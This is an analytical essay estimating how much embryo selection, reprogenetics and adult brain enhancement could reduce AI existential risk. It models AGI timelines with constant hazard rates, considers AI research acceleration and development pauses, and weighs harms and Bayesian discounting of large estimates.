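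All of these gains are calculated, because nobody has followed selected children to adulthood. The actual gains will probably be smaller. *PEStimate*, a 2026 paper on screening for disease, finds that earlier models overstated the benefits by ignoring the chance that the chosen embryo would not be born. Parents also care about other things, and in the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses why most of them do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. According to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026), the American advertising industry's watchdog concluded that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy, and the company will appeal.

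Expectations for embryo selection were once higher. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points, assuming that a genetic score captured all the relevant differences. *Embryo selection*, Gwern Branwen's extension of their work, reduced that maximum to about nine. With the scores available in 2016, the gain was about three points, or less than one after allowing for embryos lost during IVF.

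The larger gains all come from methods that nobody can use yet. To estimate the gain for a child grown from a heavily selected or edited cell, tsvibt starts with a genetic score that explains at least 12% of the variation in IQ. Raising such a score by one standard deviation should raise IQ by about a third of a standard deviation. Raising it by ten should add 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, if the effects keep adding up that far beyond the normal range. Editing genes in an adult's brain would do less, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active, the brain has passed its most flexible years, and the edits would miss many cells. tsvibt's optimistic limit for adult editing is two or three standard deviations.

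| Method | Predicted gain in IQ points | Share of the 105-point target |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten embryos, sceptical essay's ceiling | 6 | 6% |
| Best of ten embryos, Nucleus in 2026 | 7.2 | 7% |
| Best of ten embryos, Shulman and Bostrom in 2014 | 11.5 | 11% |
| Gene editing in adult brains, optimistic limit | 30–45 | 29–43% |
| Selecting or editing cells before making an embryo | 50 | 48% |

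Even the most powerful method takes an average child less than halfway to the target. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Anomaly said that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

### What a higher average does to the extremes

A group can include people seven standard deviations above the mean even if its average is far lower. If a million children each gained 50 IQ points, and their scores followed the usual bell curve around the new average of 150, about 120 of them would be at least seven standard deviations above today's mean. Benson-Tilsen's goal of many such people therefore looks more achievable if millions of families use the technology. This is a rough estimate because nobody knows whether the bell curve holds that far out, and heavy selection would probably narrow it somewhat.

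A gain of 7.2 points is useless for this purpose, because on the same assumptions it would take about 28 billion children to expect a single one at seven standard deviations. But the gain matters a lot at less extreme levels. Among a million ordinary children, about 32 have IQs above 160, and that number would rise to about 216 if every child gained 7.2 points.

If alignment needs people with IQs of 160, large-scale embryo selection could multiply the supply almost sevenfold, but it will not provide people with IQs of 205 if those are needed. Because we don't know how much ability is required, the expected benefit rises gradually with intelligence instead of jumping at a threshold, as with effort. Even so, a population that gained seven points would have almost no chance of producing anyone with the highest ability that might be required.

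### How many people make 10% more effort?

In an alignment field of 10,000 ordinary researchers, increasing effective effort by ten per cent would take the work of another 1,000. Adding 100 enhanced researchers who each did the work of ten ordinary ones would be enough, as would adding ten who each did the work of a hundred. If enhanced researchers replaced ordinary ones instead of adding to them, it would take 1,000 who each did the work of two. These figures assume that they work for the whole period, so more would be needed if they started late.

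If a weaker form of enhancement made each researcher 5% more productive, enhancing the entire field would add only 5% to its effort and raise the chance of a solution by about half a percentage point. Most people who received the enhancement would go into other work, so a programme would have to reach a very large number of families to have even that effect.

Nobody knows how much more alignment research a person with an IQ of 150 does than one with an IQ of 143. Counting a cleverer researcher as a fixed number of ordinary ones may understate the difference, because cleverer people might choose better things to work on. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* likens some problem-solving to a search through a tree of branching options. If a solution takes twenty steps, with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible paths. A researcher who can rule out one bad option at every step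 has 9²⁰ left to search, about an eighth as many. In the log-uniform model, being eight times as efficient adds 23 percentage points to the chance of success.

Real research is much messier than this, and seven IQ points may not improve judgement by that much. The example also assumes that the right option is always among the ten. Someone who thinks alignment needs an idea that no present researcher could consider would reject this assumption, and would be right to expect little from better pruning. This seems to me the hardest part of the disagreement to settle, because researchers who lack an idea can't tell whether it is slightly or hopelessly out of their reach.

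### AI systems that do research

The calculation so far includes only human effort, but AI systems can do research too. Suppose they add the equivalent of 90,000 researchers to the original 10,000. Enhanced people who do the work of 1,000 researchers now add 1% to the total instead of 10%, and raise the chance of a solution by 11 basis points instead of 103. If AI systems bring the total to a million, the increase is about one basis point. In the log-uniform model, the value of a fixed amount of extra work is roughly inversely proportional to the work others do.

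AI systems would also produce much of the increase in the chance of a solution themselves. Multiplying the effort by 100 adds 50 percentage points to that chance, provided that the problem's range of difficulty extends that far. Enhanced people would then matter mainly in the harder cases that AI systems had failed to solve, which strengthens the argument for very large gains over small ones.

Benson-Tilsen does not expect AI to speed up the most important research very much, because slow coding is not what holds it back. This is a reason to discount AI systems that mainly write code, but not systems that can find new ideas, since those would compete with enhanced people at the work that is supposed to make enhancement valuable.

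Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that people could not check an AI's solution to alignment is more serious here. Work that nobody can trust should not count as effort towards a solution. Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 proposals a year and human experts can properly check 100. Enhanced people who raised the number checked to 110 would add 10% to the useful work, and they would still add 10% if the AI systems produced a million proposals. If AI systems can also check proposals reliably, enhanced people lose this advantage.

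## How much risk reduction is left after waiting for enhanced people to grow up?

Enhanced people can't contribute to alignment research until they are old enough to do it. A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 20 in 2047, and the methods that could produce very large gains don't exist yet. If AGI arrives before the child grows up, the enhancement will come too late to help.

### What an earlier start is worth

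Benson-Tilsen quantifies this problem in his 2022 essay *The benefit of intervening sooner*. He imagines a plan that would end the danger from AGI once it was complete, and calculates what humanity gains if the plan starts some years earlier. Starting sooner makes no difference if AGI comes before the earlier completion date, when the plan is too late either way, or after the later one, when it is in time either way. The gain is therefore the probability that AGI arrives between the two dates.

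Nobody knows how long the plan would take, so the calculation averages over the possibilities. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability density for the plan taking *t* years, and let *F*(*u*) be the probability that AGI has arrived by year *u*. If the plan could start in year *s*₁ or, later, in year *s*₂, then

gain = ∫ *f*(*t*) × [*F*(*t* + *s*₂) − *F*(*t* + *s*₁)] d*t*,

with *t* running from zero to infinity. The square bracket is the chance that AGI arrives between the two completion dates when the plan takes *t* years. Suppose, as Benson-Tilsen does in a deliberately implausible example, that AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in each of the next hundred years. Each year of head start is then worth one percentage point, multiplied by the chance that the plan finishes within the century.

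His main example is human enhancement. For the first 20 years after somebody creates the method, enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment. They then have to complete ten stages of research, one after another, each taking two years on average, so the whole plan takes an average of 40 years. AGI has a constant hazard rate of 5%, meaning that if it has not yet arrived, it has a 5% chance of arriving in the next year. At that rate, AGI is more likely than not to arrive within 14 years.

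A constant hazard makes the integral easy to do by hand. The chance of reaching year *n* without AGI is 0.95ⁿ, and the gain splits into two factors:

gain = (0.95^*s*₁ − 0.95^*s*₂) × (average of 0.95^*t*).

The first factor is the chance that AGI arrives between the two starting dates. The second is the chance that no AGI arrives during the plan, which is 13.5% for a plan of this kind. Starting in year 5 instead of year 10 gives 0.175 × 0.135, or just under 0.024.

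Benson-Tilsen reports a risk reduction of 0.023 for that case and 0.018 for starting in year 10 instead of year 15. Starting ten years earlier reduces risk by 0.042 if the start moves from year 15 to year 5, and by 0.032 if it moves from year 20 to year 10. With a hazard of 3%, starting in year 10 instead of year 15 reduces risk by 0.031, because AGI is less likely to arrive before the plan is nearly complete.

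The plan in this model is decisive, since a finished plan removes the danger and an unfinished one does nothing. But starting it sooner has only a marginal effect. Humanity survives in 10.4% of futures if the plan starts in year 5 and in 8.1% if it starts in year 10, a difference of about two percentage points. Most real decisions about enhancement are probably also about timing, because fertility medicine and stem cell research are advancing anyway and a donor or a government mainly affects how soon the technology arrives.

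In this model, "starting" means having a working method, so a laboratory that began developing one today and needed ten years would start in year 10.

### A rescue in year 40 instead of year 50

In 2026 Benson-Tilsen gave a simpler illustration that leaves out the research stages. It compares a world that becomes safe in year 40 with one that becomes safe in year 50. At a hazard of 5%, the chance that AGI arrives in between is

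0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.129 − 0.077 = 0.052,

or about five percentage points. At a hazard of 10%, which he calls extremely aggressive, it is 0.0148 − 0.0052, or about one point. He concludes that even people who expect AGI soon should see a large benefit in speeding up enhancement.

That conclusion no longer holds if the hazard doubles again, to 20%. The gain is then about 1.2 basis points, because humanity has only a 0.013% chance of reaching year 40 without AGI.

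| Yearly hazard | Even chance of AGI within | Gain from a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 96 basis points |
| 2.2% | 31 years | 819 basis points |
| 3% | 23 years | 776 basis points |
| 5% | 14 years | 516 basis points |
| 10% | 7 years | 96 basis points |
| 20% | 3 years | 1.2 basis points |

The gain peaks at a hazard of about 2.2% and is almost the same at 0.1% as at 10%. When the hazard is low, AGI will probably come so late that a rescue in year 50 would do just as well as an earlier one, and when it is high, AGI will probably come before either rescue.

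Few people are sure which row they are in. Suppose someone gives 80% to a hazard of 20% and the remaining 20% to a hazard of 3%. The gain is then

0.80 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 776 ≈ 156 basis points,

and more than 99% of it comes from the slow worlds. It would be wrong to average the two hazards first. The average is 16.6%, and a constant hazard of 16.6% gives a gain of only 6 basis points. The mistake matters because survival is itself evidence about the hazard. If ten years pass without AGI, this person should raise the probability of the slow world from 20% to 63%, and after twenty years it should be 92%. A single average hazard leaves no room for that kind of learning.

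For anyone who expects AGI soon, the estimate depends almost entirely on how likely they think they are to be wrong about the timing. Changing the fast hazard from 20% to 40% hardly affects it.

### Scaling the result down

These figures assume that AGI brings catastrophe unless the rescue comes first, and that the rescue is certain to work. Benson-Tilsen tells readers to scale his 2022 results down for both reasons.

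The invented inputs from the earlier worked example were 50% for enhancement working, 40% for enough people going into safety, and an average cut of 2.8 percentage points from a risk of 20%. With these, the 156 basis points shrink to

156 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.028 ≈ 0.9 basis points.

The same discounts reduce the 516 basis points at a 5% hazard to about 2.9. At a 20% hazard, less than one microdoom remains. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would put the risk in these late futures near 100% instead of 20%. If enhanced people then had a 10% chance of removing that risk, the mixture would give 156 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.10, or about 3 basis points.

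These values all assume a ten-year head start. If enhancement would otherwise never happen, the comparison is between a rescue in year 40 and no rescue, so the programme can help in every future where AGI comes after year 40. Under the mixture, the probability of such a future is 5.9%. The worked example assumed a 15% chance of being ready before AGI. Using 5.9% instead lowers its total from 8.4 basis points to 3.3.

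There are reasons to discount the slow worlds further. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI takes over all of AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It suggests that on longer timelines there will be less risk to remove, and governments and philanthropists will already be putting far more into removing it. It also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 55–90% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments may have more influence if AGI comes later. If that is right and extends to the 2060s, preventing a catastrophe then would be worth at most about two thirds as much as preventing one in 2035, though both assumptions are shaky. But Forethought also finds that projects with a slow payoff, such as recruiting school pupils, are worth most on long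 timelines, and enhancement is an extreme case.

Benson-Tilsen would reply that worlds where AGI arrives late are neglected for a bad reason. If everyone believes AGI is coming soon, each funder supports the projects that would help soonest, and projects that need thirty years get nothing. This could happen even if the shared belief were correct, because no funder checks what the others have left out. The argument affects how much an extra dollar achieves, perhaps by a lot, but not the probability that AGI arrives between year 40 and year 50.

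### Would adult methods be faster?

Enhancing adults would shorten the wait. In the 2022 model, removing the 20 years of childhood multiplies the gain by 1/0.95²⁰, or about 2.8. At a hazard of 10% the multiplier is 8, and at 20% it is 87. Someone who was sure of the 20% hazard should therefore prefer an adult method to reprogenetics even if the adult method were 50 times less likely to work, provided both would be ready at the same time.

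Benson-Tilsen accepts this logic. He says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project if there were one. He puts the childhood delay at 15 to 20 years, noting that John von Neumann started making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. But he objects that adult methods would not be ready at the same time as reprogenetics.

Billions of living people already carry different combinations of genes, so researchers can study how genes affect intelligence without enhancing anyone. No comparable data exist for brain implants or for editing the genes of adult neurons. A team would have to treat a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for a single result, which practice at the tests could easily distort. Animals are good for checking safety but not for measuring gains in human-like intelligence. The treatment might also take years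 to show its full effect, because a person would need time to develop new ways of thinking. Since each experiment depends on the last, he expects the process to take decades.

Reprogenetics has a commercial advantage too. The technology for reducing a child's risk of disease is almost the same as that for raising intelligence, so parents, doctors and investors have reasons unrelated to AI to support it. Most methods of enhancing adults would involve brain surgery or something like it, and few healthy people would pay for that.

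His comparison is a little too favorable to reprogenetics. Researchers can test the separate steps quickly in cells and animals, but nobody can confirm that a heavily selected or edited embryo becomes a brilliant adult until that person has grown up. He relies on existing genetic data in place of that final test, but those data come from people within the normal range, and strong enhancement would go well beyond it.

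Suppose reprogenetics is ready in ten years, so that the first enhanced adults appear in year 30. A method of enhancing existing adults that is equally powerful and equally likely to work is better if it is ready before then. If it is half as likely to work, it has to be ready by about year 16 at a hazard of 5%, but only by year 27 at a hazard of 20%. These deadlines are late enough that adult methods deserve more attention than they get, even on Benson-Tilsen's assumption that they need decades.

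### The evidence on timelines in late 2026

Benson-Tilsen grants that reprogenetics would be almost totally useless against AGI that came within 15 years. But he doesn't think anyone should be very confident that AGI will come that soon. In his view, AI systems got most of their abilities by imitating records of human thought, which would explain their rapid improvement without implying that they can form good new concepts. And if AGI is five years away, he thinks there is little anyone can do about it, which is a reason to work on plans that would help if it comes later.

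The most important recent evidence on this comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

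The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would show how long the acceleration might last (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

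If the finding is roughly right, it seems to greatly weaken Benson-Tilsen's point that slow coding is not what holds back the most important research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two or three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra puts the labour speed-up needed today at perhaps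 ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

Instantaneous coding alone would produce a tenfold speed-up only if coding had been 90% of researchers' work. AI must therefore be helping with much of the rest, including choosing and interpreting experiments. Benson-Tilsen can still say that Anthropic is getting faster at improving a kind of system that will never become AGI. METR's evidence does not settle this, since much of it concerns tasks with clear answers. But he now has to argue that AGI requires a missing idea that researchers would not find even with ten times the labour.

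Many forecasters shortened their timelines after the METR assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the one who expected the superhuman researcher soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

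Other groups expect AGI later. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals, the median respondent guessed that AGI would arrive in 2032 and was 90% confident of it by 2040. The 90% figure corresponds to a yearly hazard of about 15%. At that rate, a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 adds 12 basis points of risk reduction.

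The slowest forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. Taken as a single forecast, these answers imply a yearly hazard of 2–3% until 2065, which is close to the value at which speeding up enhancement helps most. They leave a 20% chance that AGI arrives between 2065 and 2100. Spread evenly, that is about six percentage points for the decade in which a ten-year head start would matter.

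A ten-year head start is therefore worth about 50 times as much on the panel's forecast as on the national security survey's. The panel answered half a year before METR published its assessment, and some of its members would presumably give earlier dates now. Replacing the slow forecast with the fast one would still be a mistake. METR's assessment is strong evidence about the next year or two, but weaker evidence about whether progress would continue if the present methods ran into a serious obstacle. The only futures that matter much for enhancement are those where progress meets such an obstacle or governments intervene.

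The two-hazard mixture shows how much the new evidence could matter. Someone who thought the fast world (20% hazard) and the slow world (3% hazard) equally likely would put the gain at 389 basis points. The gain falls to 156 with 80% on the fast world, 40 with 95%, and 9 with 99%. If METR's findings are five times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, someone who began at 80% should move to about 95%, which cuts the gain by about three quarters. The earlier discounts for failure and for catastrophes that would not have happened anyway then reduce the gain to about a fifth of a basis point.

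### How a pause would change the estimate

A long pause in AI development would add to the time before AGI, and enhancement needs time more than anything else. Imagine that a pause begins today, that nobody builds AGI while it lasts, and that the danger then resumes at its old hazard. After a 30-year pause, a rescue in year 40 comes only ten years into the danger. At a hazard of 20%, the gain from a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 rises from 1.2 basis points to

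0.8¹⁰ − 0.8²⁰ = 0.107 − 0.012 = 0.096,

or about 960 basis points.

According to Benson-Tilsen, if humanity has only one long-term way out, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause a year longer. Either change leaves one year less in which AGI could arrive first.

The pauses that AI companies have proposed are far shorter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. During the wait, research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. *Dario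 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, recommend a much longer delay. In their scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The table shows how delays of these lengths would change the gain from a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50, before any discount for failure.

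| Delay to AGI | 5% hazard | 20% hazard | 80% belief in a 20% hazard, 20% in a 3% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 516 | 1.2 | 156 |
| 37 days (Anthropic's 14-day wait) | 518 | 1.2 | 157 |
| 126 days (a 60-day wait) | 525 | 1.3 | 158 |
| 10 years (*AI 2040*) | 861 | 11 | 219 |
| 30 years | 2,403 | 958 | 1,154 |

*All gains are in basis points.*

The waiting periods make almost no difference to enhancement, though they may have other effects. A ten-year delay raises the estimate by about 40% for someone with mixed beliefs. With a 30-year delay, two thirds of the gain in the last column comes from the fast world, which contributed almost nothing before. Someone who expects AGI very soon therefore has little reason to support enhancement unless there is a long pause, which would give them a strong one.

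The table probably overstates the effect of the longest delay. Computing power would keep getting cheaper during a pause that covered only AI research, so the hazard could be higher after the pause than before it. Ordinary researchers would also have 30 more years to work on alignment. If they lowered the risk from 20% to 5%, enhanced people would have only a quarter as much risk left to remove.

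Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland disagrees, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Even the ten-year delay would end when a child conceived today was 12 or 13. If strong reprogenetics took another ten years to develop, the first people to benefit from it would turn 20 in the late 2050s, so a pause would have to last about three times as long to give them time to grow up.

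## Could enhancement raise the risk, and can a few basis points be estimated?

A marginal estimate of an enhancement programme's benefit can be negative, whereas the all-or-nothing framing counts the worst outcome, failure, as zero. In the worked example, the estimated reduction in risk fell from 8.4 basis points to 3.9 after including futures in which too few enhanced people go into safety and the rest raise the risk by one percentage point. If they raised it by two, the estimate would be −0.6, and humanity would be slightly safer without the programme.

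Some of the harm could also come early. A quarrel over whether to create enhanced children could start at once, years before those children could do alignment research. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of to expect that enhancement would make AGI more dangerous, and several of the harms he describes could come early. Political conflict over enhancement could draw attention away from AI regulation. Companies might hurry to build AGI before enhanced people could replace or stop them, and governments might hurry if their rivals were enhancing people and not sharing the technology. There could be early benefits too, since people who expected a generation of geniuses might feel less need for AGI. If AGI arrives within 20 years, reprogenetics can affect the risk only through reactions like these.

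Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe everything on his list, although he says that some of it gives him "real pause".

### How enhanced people could do harm

The most obvious danger is that enhanced people would join AGI research. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes between research that scales up proven ideas in large data centres and speculative research that looks for new ideas. Speculative research depends more on difficult ideas, so extra intelligence would speed it up more. It is also hard to regulate, and it appeals to clever people who like ambitious technical puzzles. Scaling depends less on ideas but offers money and status. People have kept joining it despite many public warnings about AGI, and enhanced children might grow up to do the same if the warnings and salaries were similar.

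AGI research may also make better use of extra talent than alignment research does. Someone trying to make AI more capable can run an experiment and see whether it worked. A new training method can be combined with many existing designs, and many people can try different variations at once. In alignment, according to Benson-Tilsen, the most important problems will appear only in a real AGI, so researchers can learn little from experiments today. Progress often means learning why a whole class of solutions must fail, and newcomers have to understand most of those results before they know where to look. The work also takes patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, and IQ predicts these traits less well than it predicts technical skill.

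If alignment requires much rarer ability than building AGI does, moderately smarter people might mostly help AGI builders. Suppose AGI research can use anyone with an IQ above 160, but alignment needs people above 205. If a million children each gained 50 IQ points, about 250,000 of them would be above 160 and about 120 above 205, a ratio of roughly 2,000 to one. Embryo selection, the only method on sale, would produce many more people above 160 and almost nobody above 205. On these assumptions, the harmful kind of enhancement would come first. But the assumption about alignment is doubtful because nobody knows how hard the problem is, so even small gains have some chance of helping.

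Regulation could fall behind as well. Persuading politicians to restrict AGI takes explanation, negotiation and time for people to absorb an alarming idea, and few of the people who have to be persuaded would be enhanced. If a treaty needs 30 years and AGI needs 35, but enhanced researchers cut the 35 years to 28, AGI arrives before the treaty. Speeding up alignment by the same proportion would not help if alignment was already going to take longer than AGI, because AGI would still come first. Benson-Tilsen expects something like a threshold beyond which regulators can no longer keep up, and compares it to tax evasion and media piracy.

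His most general worry is that people would gain ability without wisdom. A three-year-old with the strength of an adult but not the self-control would be a disaster. Enhancement would probably target IQ because IQ is easy to measure. A commenter on the essay calls this the strongest argument against enhancement and wishes for a "WQ test" for wisdom, but admits that collecting enough data to select for it would take far too long. Someone who replied also wants a way to measure wisdom, and thinks that better ideas combined with some intelligence could increase it.

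The first families and governments to use a controversial technology may not be typical either. Parents who ignore widespread objections to enhancement might raise children who ignore objections to AGI, and a government that defied international pressure over enhancement might also defy it over AGI.

### Where very able people go

Another commenter on the essay thinks there is already evidence about what enhanced people would do. The commenter says that about 11 million people should have IQs above 145, and that almost none of them are trying to do anything about AI risk. The figure seems to assume that the whole world has the average IQ of the rich countries where researchers standardised the tests. After a reply pointed this out, the commenter lowered the estimate to six or seven million. The commenter concludes that intelligence does little for strategic competence, the ability to see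 which problems matter most and act on them. If so, more intelligence would leave humanity's main weakness in place and give it harder problems.

The observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost nobody of any ability works on AI risk. Suppose 10,000 of the world's eight billion people do. Even if people with IQs above 145 were a hundred times as likely as others to work on it, only about 800 of the seven million people in that group would, which is still almost none.

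The way able people divide between safety and AGI research matters more. Suppose there are 10,000 alignment researchers and 100,000 AGI researchers, and 1,000 enhanced people join the two fields. If 900 of them choose AGI research, it grows by 0.9%, while alignment grows by 1%. If AGI then arrives 0.9% sooner, alignment researchers have 0.9% less time, but the total effort that goes into alignment before AGI still rises by about 0.1%. If 950 choose AGI research and AGI arrives 0.95% sooner, that total falls by about 0.5%.

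In this simple model, enhancement breaks even if ten enhanced people build AI for every one who works on safety, which is the current ratio between the two fields. Enhancement therefore lowers the risk if enhanced people choose safety more often than today's researchers do, even if most of them build AI. If an extra person helps alignment only half as much as the model assumes, as Benson-Tilsen's list suggests might be the case, the break-even ratio falls to five to one.

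### How far the replies go

Benson-Tilsen's shortest answer to these worries is the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord (2006) introduced it in *The Reversal Test* to check for status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. They cite a study in which researchers offered two groups of Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60% of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's.

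The test puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that raising and lowering human intelligence would both be bad, because the current level is unlikely to be the best one.

Bostrom and Ord strengthen the test with a story. A chemical accidentally gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and a gene therapy exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were before the accident unless somebody adds more of it. Adding more would be absurd, and Bostrom and Ord conclude that enhancement would have been good even without the accident.

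This is a good argument about the overall consequences of intelligence, but Benson-Tilsen needs one about AI risk in particular. Many reasons not to poison the water have nothing to do with AI, so someone can oppose the poison and still believe that it would delay AGI and slightly improve humanity's chance of surviving it.

Bostrom and Ord note in a footnote that the test is also weaker for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. The test therefore supports a gain of seven IQ points more strongly than a gain of 50 or 105, but advocates of strong enhancement expect only the large gains to help much with alignment.

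The present level may also be a peak because laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are. Benson-Tilsen notes that a rapid change could disrupt whatever ability society has to control dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord answer a similar objection by arguing that the harms of a transition are temporary while the benefits are permanent. That is less reassuring if AGI arrives during the transition. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way for opponents to meet the burden of proof, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

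Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, also argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. This is probably true of AGI too, and it explains why alignment needs more intelligence. But it doesn't show that alignment would get more of that intelligence, or make better use of each additional person.

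He expects that widely available enhancement would help the majority, who don't want anyone to build AGI, to restrain the minority who do. But if the method is reprogenetics, most adults will be unenhanced for decades after the first enhanced people start work.

In another reply, he says he suspects that some clever people build AGI because they were bullied, stifled at school or short of friends who could keep up with them, and so came to prefer projects that need nobody's permission. With many more gifted children around, fewer would grow up that way. He says this might explain "4% or 40%" of cases. Enhancement might noticeably change how able people divide between the two fields if the figure is 40%, but at 4% other influences would hide the effect.

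His last reply is that if society turns intelligence into danger, it has a deep problem that will take intelligence to solve. He doubts the sincerity of critics who say enhancement would increase the risk but don't try to find out why society works that way. Some may be insincere, but people who think society turns intelligence into danger can reasonably oppose adding more intelligence, even if they don't know how to fix the problem.

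I think these replies together make a positive net effect somewhat more likely than not, mainly because of the reversal test and the point that AGI may allow only one attempt. None of them shows that the net effect is positive.

### Why a large estimate should shrink

Suppose someone weighs all of this and estimates that enhancement would lower the risk by 50 basis points. Even if the method is unbiased, the optimizer's curse (Smith and Winkler 2006) is a reason to expect a smaller reduction. When people estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best, they tend to choose one whose value they have overestimated.

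If a funder estimates the effects of three programmes that don't change AI risk, with errors that have a standard deviation of 100 basis points, the best-looking programme will appear to lower the risk by 85 basis points on average. With 30 such programmes, the figure rises to about 200, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate is smaller when the programmes differ a lot in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, revised their figures for this effect but not its direction.

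Most people who advocate enhancement to reduce AI risk chose it because it looked more promising than the alternatives, so the curse applies to their estimates.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement made before seeing the estimate about how large such effects usually are. *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a simple rule for doing this when both the prior and the estimate's error follow a bell curve. The rule averages the estimate and the prior's mean, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance, the square of its standard deviation. GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, to work out the mathematics.

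Take a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 basis points. This is less sceptical than it may sound. If there is a 3% chance that enough enhanced people will be working on safety in time, as in the worked example, an overall effect of 5 basis points means that they change the risk by about 1.7 percentage points when they do. Now add an estimate of 50 basis points with an error of 100:

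adjusted estimate = 50 × 5² / (5² + 100²) = 50 × 25 / 10,025 ≈ 0.12 basis points.

More than 99% of the estimated benefit has gone. The standard deviation has fallen only from 5 to 4.99, and the chance that enhancement lowers the risk at all is 51%. The calculation that produced the 50 was so imprecise that including it makes almost no difference.

Other inputs give very different answers. The table uses the same estimate of 50 basis points throughout.

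| Standard deviation of the prior | Error of the estimate | Adjusted estimate | Chance that enhancement lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.12 | 51% |
| 5 | 20 | 2.9 | 73% |
| 50 | 100 | 10 | 59% |
| 50 | 20 | 43 | 99% |

*The first three columns are in basis points.*

The estimate of 8.4 from the worked example also shrinks, to 0.84 if its error is 15 and the prior has a standard deviation of 5. The chance that the effect is beneficial is then 57%.

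The rule discounts extravagant claims especially heavily. If the error is always as large as the estimate, an estimate of 5 basis points shrinks to 2.5, one of 50 to 0.5, and one of 500 to 0.05. GiveWell regards this as a strength, because an unsupported claim should not win merely by being extreme. But the result depends on the shape of the bell curve. With a standard deviation of 5, a true effect of 50 is ten standard deviations from the centre, so it is practically impossible under this prior. People who support enhancement as a long shot think that large effects are unlikely but possible. If we allow a 5% chance that the right standard deviation is 100 instead of 5, the adjusted estimate rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 basis points.

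*Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity* criticised GiveWell's argument. In a reply, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky agreed that a vast possible gain does not disqualify a project, but added that it does not make the project a good one either.

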